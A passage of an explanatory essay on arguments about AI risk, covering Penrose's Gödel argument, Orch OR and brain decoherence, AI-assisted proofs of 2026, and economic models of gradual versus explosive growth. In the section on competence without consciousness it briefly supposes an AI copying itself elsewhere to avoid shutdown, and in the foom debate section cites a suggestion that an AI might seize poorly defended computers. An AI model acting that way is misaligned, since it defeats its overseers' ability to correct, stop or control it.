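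One of Penrose's two replies comes from evolution. Our ancestors had to build shelters and trap mammoths, and natural selection would hardly have given them a hidden algorithm for advanced mathematics. He thinks it could have favoured a general ability to understand, which mathematicians later put to new uses. This is plausible, but that ability could just as well be computable. Penrose calls it non-computational because of Gödel's theorem, so the evolutionary argument adds no independent support for that claim.

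Penrose's other reply is more relevant to modern AI. Engineers might not understand the finished network inside a mathematical robot, but they would know the procedures that produced it. Penrose argues that those procedures would be enough to build a formal system containing everything such robots could reliably establish. To remove chance errors, he imagines comparing the conclusions of many possible robots in many possible environments.

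McDermott doubts that anyone could know the resulting system to be sound. The simulation would have to include the robots' surroundings, their teachers and perhaps whole communities of mathematicians, and someone would then have to prove that no combination of chance events could lead them all into error. A person can know how a developer trains a network without knowing whether everything the network accepts is true.

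### Penrose's later argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that avoids having to inspect F at all. Most reviewers missed it, to Penrose's surprise. In Chalmers's simplified version, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that F captures all my mathematical reasoning, or "I am F" for short.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound. So on this supposition F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the extra assumption "I am F".
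3. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But F′ is exactly what I am reasoning with, since I am F plus the assumption that I am F. This is a contradiction.
6. So I am not F, and the same goes for every other formal system.

Chalmers considers this argument much better than the earlier ones. It doesn't matter how complicated F is, because the reasoner trusts F only because they trust themselves. He concludes that the flaw is the premise that we know we are sound. That premise leads to a contradiction even if no machine is involved.

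Chalmers's proof uses the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". If I believed it, it would be false, and my beliefs would not be sound. So if I am sound, I do not believe it, which makes it true. Suppose I am also certain that I am sound. Then I can conclude that the sentence is true, so I believe it, which makes my beliefs unsound. Penrose blamed the contradiction in his argument on the assumption "I am F", but Chalmers reaches a similar one without assuming that I am a computer.

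Penrose replied that his argument requires soundness only for statements that a particular computation never stops, and "I do not believe this sentence" is not one of those. He described an imaginary being that judges only statements of this kind and is always right. The being could trust its own judgments without contradiction. This is a good answer to the charge that trusting oneself is always inconsistent, but it does not show that the rest of the argument works.

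Logicians have since tried to write out the argument in full and found problems with it. It needs notions of truth and proof that can apply to statements about truth and proof, and such notions tend to produce paradoxes. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner constructed a natural system with such notions and showed that Penrose's argument is invalid in it. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory can express the argument in a straightforward way. A modified version works in one theory, but only by relying on a feature that the paper calls pathological.

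One can reject these arguments without believing that the mind is a computer. Feferman found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but said that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that opinion. He also found several technical errors in Penrose's book. Penrose acknowledged them, and both agreed that correcting them left the main argument unchanged. Feferman doubted the computational model because mathematicians find proofs through experience and inspiration, not by searching mechanically through every possible proof. That is a reason to doubt that the mind works like one crude kind of program, but it doesn't prove that no program could do what mathematicians do.

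### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are mathematical problems about whether certain equations have whole-number solutions that the mind can never solve, or both.

The argument starts with an ideal mathematician who never makes a mistake and never runs out of time. If some machine printed exactly the statements this mathematician could ever prove, all of them would be true, so the machine's formal system would be consistent and its Gödel sentence would be true. But the machine would never print that sentence, so the mathematician could never prove it by any method. Avoiding such unreachable truths requires that no machine match the mathematician.

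Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no mathematical problem is beyond it, but he did not think he could prove either belief. He hoped that a proof of the mind's superiority would become possible once logicians had resolved the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves. The same paradoxes are a problem for Penrose's later argument.

Koellner reports that William Reinhardt later stated explicit assumptions about truth, proof and the ideal mathematician, and proved Gödel's either-or conclusion from them. Reinhardt also proved that the same assumptions are compatible with the ideal mathematician being a machine. Timothy Carlson showed that the mathematician could even know that they were a machine, though not which one. Lucas's argument and Penrose's first argument therefore cannot succeed without stronger assumptions, and Koellner finds it hard to see what those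 would be. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) reports that Gödel and other leading logicians rejected the claim that his theorem alone proves the mind is not a machine.

The ideal mathematician is also very unlike a person. In Reinhardt's framework, they know every truth of elementary logic, including ones with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. A proof that such a being surpassed every machine would not show that any living mathematician does.

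## Whether the brain uses quantum effects, and whether capable AI needs them

If Penrose is right that human understanding is not computable, the brain must use some physical process that no computer can imitate. He did not think established physics contained such a process, so he looked to a question that quantum theory leaves open. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff developed his answer into a theory called orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR).

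### The steps of Orch OR

A quantum object can be in a superposition, a combination of states that exclude each other in everyday life, such as being in one place and being in another. Measuring the object gives only one of these states. Physicists call this change the collapse, or reduction, of the quantum state. They disagree about its cause, which Penrose thinks is gravity.

Orch OR places these collapses in microtubules, hollow protein tubes about 24 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape. Thirteen columns of a protein called tubulin form the wall of each tube. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, defend the theory, which in their account works roughly as follows:

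1. A tubulin molecule can take either of two slightly different shapes. Quantum events inside it control which, so it can be in a superposition of both.
2. The superposition extends over many tubulins, while a gel of another protein, actin, surrounds the microtubules and isolates them.
3. Each shape puts the molecule's mass in a slightly different place. Mass bends space and time, so the superposition contains two slightly different geometries of space-time. Penrose thinks this is unstable.
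4. The superposition collapses by itself after a time of about ħ/E. Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E is a gravitational energy that grows with the amount of mass in two places.
5. The gel turns liquid, and the microtubules, now in definite states, affect what the neuron does.

The collapse takes about half a second for a billion tubulins. A thousand neurons supply that many if a tenth of their tubulin takes part.

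The collapse is also supposed to be the source of non-computability. According to Gassab, Pusuluk and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective*, the theory treats consciousness as a series of such events, which no computable process could produce. They add that recent versions of Orch OR use superposed arrangements of electric charge within the tubulin instead of superposed shapes.

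Nobody has observed gravity collapsing a quantum state. An experiment has ruled out a similar proposal by the physicist Lajos Diósi, which predicted that collapses would emit radiation. Penrose's version predicts no such radiation, so the experiment did not test it.

### Why a quantum brain could still be computable

The brain could easily turn out to use quantum effects without doing anything non-computable, though people often treat the two claims as the same.

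An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer by storing one number for each possible combination of the quantum bits' states. Fifty quantum bits have 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵, so the simulation quickly becomes impractical as bits are added. However, it only requires more time and memory, and a Turing machine has unlimited amounts of both. Quantum computers may therefore solve some problems much faster than ordinary ones, but they cannot solve non-computable problems. Quantum measurements also have random outcomes, which a computer can simulate by drawing random numbers with the right probabilities.

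Hagan and colleagues suggest that a biological quantum computer might provide the non-computational element that Penrose wants. An ordinary quantum computer could not, because Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem would apply to it as much as to a laptop. Orch OR requires quantum collapse itself to follow a law that no computer could work out, and nobody has written down such a law or found evidence of one.

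Other quantum theories of the brain don't need this extra step. Gassab and colleagues describe the Posner model of cognition, in which linked quantum states of atomic nuclei in clusters of phosphate help neurons fire together. If that is correct, the brain contains something like a quantum computer, but an ordinary computer could still in principle compute everything it does.

A quantum brain might nonetheless be much faster in practice. But the best-known problem on which quantum computers should be far faster is factoring very large numbers, which people are very bad at. If the brain is a powerful quantum computer, it doesn't seem to use that power on the problems that suit quantum computers. And if AI turned out to need quantum computers, developers could use them too.

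### How long a superposition could last in the brain

A superposition lasts only while the surroundings carry no record of which state the object is in. A single molecule bouncing off the object can destroy the superposition. Physicists call this loss decoherence, and it is why many quantum devices work only at extremely low temperatures. The inside of a brain cell is warm, wet and full of moving charges.

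Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how quickly decoherence would happen in the brain. He began with a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so in the superposition about a million ions are both inside and outside the cell. Collisions with water molecules and other ions would destroy this superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

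For microtubules, he considered a kink that travels along the tube in its pattern of electric charge, and supposed the kink was in two places at once. He ignored collisions and counted only the electrical pull of the nearest ion in the surrounding fluid. That pull alone would destroy the superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The brain processes that matter for thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times as long.

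Hagan and colleagues replied that Tegmark had not modelled the superposition that Orch OR proposes. In Orch OR, tubulins are in a superposition of shapes, with each atomic nucleus displaced by only about its own width, whereas Tegmark had assumed a displacement at least as large as the whole tube. They also treated tubulin as a dipole (a molecule with a positive and a negative end) instead of a large net charge, and accounted for how the surrounding fluid weakens electric forces. With these changes, the superposition lasts 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds.

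The complaint about the target is fair, but most of the improvement comes from assuming a much smaller displacement. Their formula divides by the displacement, so reducing it by about seven orders of magnitude accounts for about seven of the eight or nine orders they gained. They also used the dipole of a single tubulin, whereas Orch OR needs around a billion tubulins in superposition together. A larger superposition normally decoheres faster because the surroundings can disturb it in more places.

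Even if a superposition of a billion tubulins could last for 10⁻⁴ seconds, that would be 5,000 times too short for the half-second collapse. Hagan and colleagues suggest that the actin gel and ordered layers of water might shield a whole bundle of microtubules, which would extend the time to between a hundredth and a tenth of a second. They also suggest that the cell's supply of energy might keep the superposition going, much as outside power maintains a laser beam. Experimenters could look for these effects, but nobody has measured a superposition lasting that long in a living cell.

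| Process | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Neuron both firing and not firing, Tegmark | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Microtubule, Tegmark | 10⁻¹³ |
| Microtubule, Hagan and colleagues | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Microtubule with gel and ordered water, Hagan and colleagues | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| Neural activity relevant to thought | 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ |
| Orch OR collapse of a billion tubulins | 0.5 |

Another objection in the reply is that, by Tegmark's formula, superpositions last longer in warmer surroundings, whereas in laboratories they last longer in the cold. The 2004 paper *Quantum Models of Mind* reports that this criticism contains a mistake about the range of temperatures involved. In any case, the formula could be roughly right at body temperature and still fail near absolute zero, and the corrected version that Hagan and colleagues use for their own estimate also has superpositions lasting longer in warmer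 surroundings.

Dewan (2026), in *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media*, questions a different assumption. Tegmark's estimate treats every disturbance from the surroundings as independent of the one before. In a real cell, the forces on a molecule at one moment resemble those a moment earlier, so the surroundings have a kind of memory. When this memory is long enough, Dewan finds that a superposition decays slowly at first and lasts for about

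t = √(t₀ × m)

where t₀ is Tegmark's figure and m is how long the memory lasts. For ordinary cell fluid, m is only 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹³ seconds, and Dewan accepts that the original bound then holds. (The square-root formula fails when the memory is very short. It goes to zero as m does, although the paper presents it as returning to the original bound.)

The surroundings of a microtubule might have a longer memory than plain water. If that memory were 10,000 times longer, at 10⁻⁹ seconds, a superposition could last 10⁻¹¹ seconds, a hundred times longer than Tegmark estimated. But a superposition lasting 10⁻⁵ seconds would require a memory of 1,000 seconds, and one lasting half a second would require a memory of about 80,000 years. The extension therefore shows that Tegmark's figure of 10⁻¹³ seconds is not a strict upper limit, but it does not bring the duration close to what Orch OR needs. Dewan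 says the result does not establish any useful quantum coherence in microtubules.

Quantum effects far too brief to play a part in thought can still be useful to living things. Mavromatos, Mershin and Nanopoulos (2025), in *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation*, cite measurements on marine algae at room temperature, in which a superposition lasted 4 × 10⁻¹³ seconds in the proteins that gather light. That is only four times as long as Tegmark's figure for microtubules. Mavromatos and his colleagues think such effects help energy take an efficient route through the protein.

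### Experiments on microtubules and anaesthetics

Direct evidence of quantum behaviour in microtubules comes mostly from experiments with light. Gassab and colleagues describe experiments in which energy travelled about 6.6 nanometres through a microtubule, further than classical models predicted. In others, large networks of tryptophan, a component of tubulin that absorbs ultraviolet light, appeared to absorb and emit that light collectively. These results suggest that microtubules have quantum properties. But the energy travelled less than the length of one tubulin unit, which is 8 nanometres, and the theory needs a billion units to act together.

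Anaesthetics reversibly remove consciousness, so their effects on microtubules could help connect microtubules with consciousness. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that two anaesthetics, etomidate and isoflurane, shortened the distance energy travelled in microtubules to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres, a reduction of 12 to 15%. The experiment used microtubules in solution and did not test effects on a brain or on behaviour.

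The best-known animal experiment is by Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. They reasoned that if isoflurane works partly by binding to microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules should interfere with it. They repeatedly put eight male rats under isoflurane, before and after injecting them with epothilone B, one such drug, and timed how long it took before a rat placed on its back could no longer turn over. The researchers doing the timing did not know which injections contained the drug.

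After the drug, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average to lose this reflex, and seven of the eight showed an increase. The 95% confidence interval ran from 37 to 109 seconds, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the rats were always tested without the drug first, and they can build up tolerance to isoflurane, which may have contributed to the delay.

Khan and colleagues checked for tolerance in four other rats that never received the drug. After many sessions, those rats also took 69 seconds longer than at the start. The match is partly a coincidence, because that figure compares first sessions with last ones, while the figure for the drugged rats compares averages. The team calculated that tolerance would explain at most about 40 of the 69 seconds. But when they left out eight outlying measurements, the drug's apparent effect shrank to between 13 and 43 seconds, and 40 seconds of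 tolerance could explain almost all of that. A second group of rats given only dummy injections on the same schedule would have separated the drug's effect from tolerance.

*Quantum theories of consciousness*, a 2026 critical review, reports that another team broadly replicated the effect with different drugs that act on microtubules. In *Conscious active inference II*, the rat study's senior author cites supporting results in mice and a finding that an anaesthetic immobilised tadpoles by acting on their microtubules. Cancer patients who had received microtubule-stabilising chemotherapy also showed slight resistance to anaesthesia during surgery. According to Khan and colleagues, these patients needed more opioid painkillers but not significantly more anaesthetic.

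So microtubules may well have something to do with anaesthesia. That would be worth knowing, but it would not require Orch OR. Microtubules help move materials around inside neurons and help regulate their firing, so a drug that alters them could, through ordinary chemistry, change how an animal responds to anaesthetic. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction*, which is sympathetic to the theory, argues that decades of work on other targets have not produced a unified explanation of anaesthesia. This leaves room for microtubules to play a role, but it is not evidence that the role involves quantum effects.

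*Quantum theories of consciousness* describes a sharper test. The less of an anaesthetic it takes to make an animal unconscious, the more that anaesthetic should weaken quantum signals in microtubules. So far, only computer models have shown such a correlation. Even a clear success would support only the claim that consciousness depends on quantum effects in microtubules. None of these experiments tests whether anything in the brain is non-computable, and it's hard to see how one could, because a computer could also produce any finite list of measurements.

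### The AI proofs of 2026

AI's abilities can be tested much more directly. Penrose chose mathematical insight as his main example of what computers lack, and in 2026 AI systems proved several of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics and disproved others.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude's proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran four checks, one with a second, independently written checking program. He found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. He also examined whether the theorems in the code match the famous ones, since a proof checker cannot determine this.

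Alpöge and Claude worked on this proof together. Alpöge modelled it on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier setting. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Stepanov's argument needs a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced that technique with a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be and supplied what Alpöge regards as the crucial steps. NDTV's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims AI Helped Solve 167-Year-Old Math Puzzle* quotes a statement in which Alpöge wrote that he had "guided us to the right situation", after which Claude began to leave him in awe.

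Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich told the Associated Press that he expected to be satisfied by the computer's verdict, but did not yet understand the proof (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026). In Penrose's picture, people see why a statement is true, while computers follow rules without understanding them. In this case, a computer found essential parts of an argument before any person understood it.

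AI systems solved other problems with less help. In July 2026, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra returned a proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, a 50-year-old problem about covering networks with loops. It took one hour, though it was told to spend at least eight. The same month, Anthropic's model Fable, working alone, disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when certain algebraic operations can be reversed.

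In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by an AI, along with a version that the proof checker Lean can verify. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation methods is as hard as solving problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considered the proof's construction completely new.

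In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of the space into itself. The paper constructs one that does not. According to the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checks.

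Gödel's theorem did not rule out these proofs. A proof that Lean accepts is a proof in a formal system, so a computer that listed every possible proof would eventually reach it. That search would take far longer than the age of the universe, so the systems must have had some way of choosing promising steps. This ability did what mathematicians need insight to do, whether or not it should be called insight.

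One of these proofs, which Claude helped to find, showed mathematicians that a Gödel sentence is true. The sentence is Koellner's example, which is true if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true.

The proofs therefore show that computers can do work of this kind, and that even if computers don't understand, it doesn't follow that they can't do what takes understanding in people. The proofs don't refute Penrose's theory of the brain. A computer and a brain can reach the same theorem by different means, so the brain might still use something non-computable to prove it. The proofs also don't show that Claude or any other AI is conscious.

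Mathematics may also suit AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof automatically. Many tasks that matter to AI risk, such as persuading people or running a company, have no such check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as expecting the methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI itself. Someone could reasonably doubt how far the methods extend beyond that, but this doubt is about training and feedback. It gives no reason to think that the remaining tasks need quantum effects in microtubules.

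### Competence without consciousness

Even if Orch OR is entirely correct and no ordinary computer will ever be conscious, the case for serious risk barely changes, because it depends on what AI systems can do and which aims they pursue. A chess program can trap an opponent's queen without experiencing anything. Similarly, a system might copy itself to another computer to avoid a shutdown because it calculates that this is the best action, whether or not it feels fear. People could also misuse AI to design a weapon without the AI being conscious.

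Enough of what Penrose calls "artificial cleverness" could cause most of the harms described in arguments that AI is a serious risk, even if the AI cannot feel anything. Consciousness matters for other questions, such as whether people could wrong an AI by mistreating it. An AI's inability to feel may settle how people should treat it.

A lack of consciousness would limit the danger from AI if serious harm required an ability that only conscious systems can have. This is a claim about what AI can do, so anyone who makes it should be able to name the ability and say what a computer without consciousness would fail to do. Finding deep new mathematics used to be the leading candidate. Any replacement would have to be an ability that computers still lack, cannot gain without consciousness, and would need in order to do serious harm.

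Orch OR would not make such an ability permanently exclusive to people, either. Microtubules are physical objects that cells assemble from ordinary proteins. If they perform non-computable operations, engineers who understood the process could try to build a device that does the same, or grow microtubules and connect them to a computer. Mavromatos and colleagues already propose using microtubules for quantum computing at room temperature. Their model is not Orch OR, and they estimate that its superpositions last only about a millionth of a second. A working machine may therefore be very far away, but if Orch OR were confirmed, engineers would know to start with microtubules.

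## The claim that economic forces will keep the transition gradual

Many economists accept that AI could come to match people at almost everything but still expect the change to take decades, because a machine may be able to do a job for years before anyone uses it. The economist Robin Hanson expects the world economy to grow much faster, but doubts that any single AI project could get far ahead of everyone else.

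### Hanson's case against a runaway project

In late 2008 Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that it took over the world. Their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson began by imagining a company, UberTool, that picks a set of tools useful for improving one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Tools have always helped people make better tools, and such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three such bursts in human history substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

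The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. He led a team that did this for years, and in 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubts that it would have done much better even if Engelbart had travelled forward in time to see modern software. Most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users, so a project that works in secret misses most of them.

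Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far the winner of a race gets ahead. The lead tends to be large if each win makes the next one easier or success depends on a few crucial choices, and small if rivals can copy one another, share technical standards or buy parts from one another. Our form of life seems to have wiped out all trace of any other on Earth, whereas the inventors of farming and industry gained much less over their neighbours. Hanson attributes the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later transitions, which he considers a good sign.

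Yudkowsky accepted the list but added a condition, recursivity, meaning how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability. He thinks this helps explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. He also suggested that one AI might seize poorly defended computers on the internet and defend them against other AIs. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would build on their wins any more than human teams with good tools do. Engelbart's failure doesn't resolve this disagreement, because his tools left all the inventing to people, while AI that does AI research would be much more like UberTool.

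Hanson's argument is about who gets ahead, and it does not imply that the world will change gradually over decades. In another essay that year, he estimated that if the next jump in growth resembled earlier ones, the world economy would go from doubling about every 15 years to doubling every week to month. At one doubling a month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

### Why slow tasks hold back output

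Economists usually base the argument for a gradual transition on bottlenecks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat the economy as a set of tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. The effect of better machines depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If it is above 1, the economy can rely increasingly on whichever tasks are cheap. If it is below 1, every task is essential, just as a hospital with free, instant diagnoses still needs someone to perform surgery.

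Aghion and his colleagues assume the elasticity is below 1, partly because this fits a pattern the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. When an industry becomes much more productive, as in the standard example of farming, its prices fall and people often spend a smaller share of their income on it. More of the economy then consists of work that hasn't become more productive, so growth comes to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

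The arithmetic is easy when the elasticity is 0.5. Suppose all tasks are equally important, and let xᵢ be how much of task i gets done, counting today's amount as 1. Then

output = 1 ÷ (average of 1/xᵢ)

If AI makes half of the tasks free and unlimited, 1/xᵢ falls to zero for those tasks and stays at 1 for the others. The average is then 0.5, so output doubles, and it can't rise further however good AI becomes at those tasks. If AI makes 99% of tasks free, the average is 0.01 and output can rise a hundredfold.

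Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, derive a general formula for this ceiling:

largest possible gain = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here s is the share of tasks that become free and σ is the elasticity, which must be below 1. The table shows the formula's results for three elasticities.

| Share of tasks that become free | Elasticity 0.25 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.8 |
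|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.08 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 90% | 2.2 times | 10 times | 10,000 times |
| 99% | 4.6 times | 100 times | 100 million times |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. If the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else is 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer, so a large increase in software would not necessarily transform the economy. But this estimate counts only the work that software does now, and AI could greatly increase the share of tasks that software does.

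Bottlenecks hold back growth much more at the start of automation than at the end. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, automating the first 50% of tasks doubles output, and so does going from 98% to 99%. The bottleneck argument is strong while people do a large part of the essential work, and gets weaker as they do less. Once machines can do everything, it gives no reason to expect a limit on growth.

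The table also assumes that the amount of human work on each remaining task stays the same. Some people whose tasks were automated would move to the tasks that were left. If all of them did, and were as good at the new work as the people already doing it, the gains at an elasticity of 0.5 would be 4 times instead of 2, and 10,000 times instead of 100. The real gains would be lower, since an accountant can't easily retrain as a surgeon, but they could still exceed the table's figures.

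Most importantly, the model does not determine how quickly automation will spread. Aghion and colleagues show that growth can stay steady if a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year. In their example, workers continue to earn about two thirds of all income even as the tasks left to them shrink towards zero. But they assume this pace of automation, and say that economists don't know enough to predict it. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling on output would rise by about 2% a year if AI automated 2% of the remaining work each year, and would double every year if AI automated half of it.

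### How long the bottlenecks might last

Charles Jones, one of the economists behind that model, has since worked with Christopher Tonetti to estimate the pace from history. Their paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), studies American productivity growth, meaning growth in output that extra workers and equipment don't explain. They calculate that 87% of the growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, even with machines improving as fast as they did. Most of the gain came from moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. The two economists asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year, and they call this measurement "heroic".

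They then projected the trend forward in two ways. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as quickly as the computer industry has, growth eventually explodes, and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. The economists warn that their numbers are preliminary. At a talk in February 2026, as summarised by Princeton (2026), they suggested that explosive growth might be delayed by 75 years, which could give humanity time to deal with AI's existential risks. They did not claim that the risks were unreal.

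In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) also appeals to the historical record. American growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. People with a desktop computer now have 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. Yet Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era and could well accelerate growth.

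Economists disagree about the near future too. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next decade, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate of 0.7 points. After ten years, AI would have made the economy at most about 1% larger by the first estimate and about 7% larger by the second.

Critics mostly dispute the assumed pace of automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth in Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blogger's own forecast is at least 30% by then, because automation will happen "earlier than [Jones is] willing to imagine". The same model can give very different results depending on when machines are assumed to become able to do the remaining tasks.

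Past automation is a limited guide to that question. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for how easily equipment has replaced workers, which supports the assumption that tasks are hard to substitute for one another. But that estimate comes from machines that could each do only a few things. The faster projection is based on the computer industry, and even there, human engineers still did the work that machines couldn't. An AI that could learn almost any job would do much of that remaining work itself.

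National output may also be a poor measure of how fast AI is improving. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the difference between the two camps' forecasts to how seriously they take bottlenecks. In an earlier post, Coey (2025) argued that AI could radically transform large parts of the economy even while total output grows slowly. The total can grow slowly because the transformed parts have become so cheap. So even a correct forecast of 2.5% growth would not show that AI's abilities were improving slowly.

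### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, looks for signs of accelerating growth in American statistics. He defines an economic singularity as the point where growth passes 20% a year, and argues that whether one occurs depends on how easily information can replace other goods. It can't replace food, for example.

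To see what acceleration would look like, he simulated an economy with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 between computing equipment and labour. The number of workers stayed constant while equipment improved by 10% a year. Growth looked ordinary for decades, then became extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also soared, although almost all income went to the owners of equipment.

Nordhaus used seven tests of whether the economy is approaching a singularity, one based on what consumers buy and six on how firms produce. The consumer test compared prices and spending for dozens of types of goods since 1929. If information could easily replace other goods, people would spend a growing share of their money on whatever was getting cheaper fastest. Over the whole period, spending instead shifted slightly away from those goods, which reduced growth by about 0.1% a year. Five of the seven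 tests were negative. In the two positive tests, the trends were so slow that a singularity would be about a century away or more.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows 12 indicators, some of them based on his. The table compares his results with the lab's ratings from July 2026.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus, 2015 | Stanford, July 2026 |
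|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods that are getting cheaper | No | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No, it averaged 1.3% and had slowed slightly | Neutral |
| Owners of capital receive a growing share of income | Yes, by about 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Strong evidence |
| Capital goods get cheaper at an increasing rate | No | Not tracked |
| Capital grows much faster than output | No | Dropped, because it could go either way |
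| Information makes up a growing share of capital | Yes, but slowly | Mild or strong evidence, depending on the measure |
| Wages grow faster | No, growth fell from 2% to about 1% a year | Not tracked |

The lab rates two of the 12 indicators as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral, and sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". A "strong" rating means only that an indicator is unusually high compared with the years before 2020. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, were already rising long before modern AI. The lab now rates interest rates as mild evidence, up from neutral in an earlier version of the tracker.

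Other recent figures are also inconclusive. An Economist article, reprinted in The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, estimated that American output per hour grew by about 1.9% in 2025, just below the long-run average. According to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, output per worker-hour grew by roughly 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but the gain was only 0.07% after allowing for more equipment and for firms using what they had more intensively. Fortune (2026) quotes economists who see a productivity revival, one of whom notes that output in information and communication industries rose while employment there fell. Early automation would look like this, but these industries are a small part of the economy.

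The tests support Nordhaus's conclusion that an economic singularity had not begun, and later data have not overturned it. The tests are much weaker as a forecast, because his figures end around 2014 and he dated the singularity by extending their trends in a straight line, although his own simulation shows growth changing abruptly after decades of little change. In Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson called the tests a good standard for future work but said Nordhaus's model was far from the only possible one. The Stanford lab also thinks one test may be backwards. If machines drove growth by themselves, each unit of capital would probably produce more and more, so capital would fall relative to output instead of rising.

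### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's version of the argument focuses on organisations. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI as "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. Such technologies can transform society, but people have to work out how to use them. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, which they think both optimists and pessimists about superintelligence do.

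Electricity shows why this can take so long. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. Similarly, an insurance company may need new procedures, different contracts and permission from a regulator before it can let AI settle claims, and a better AI model does not provide them.

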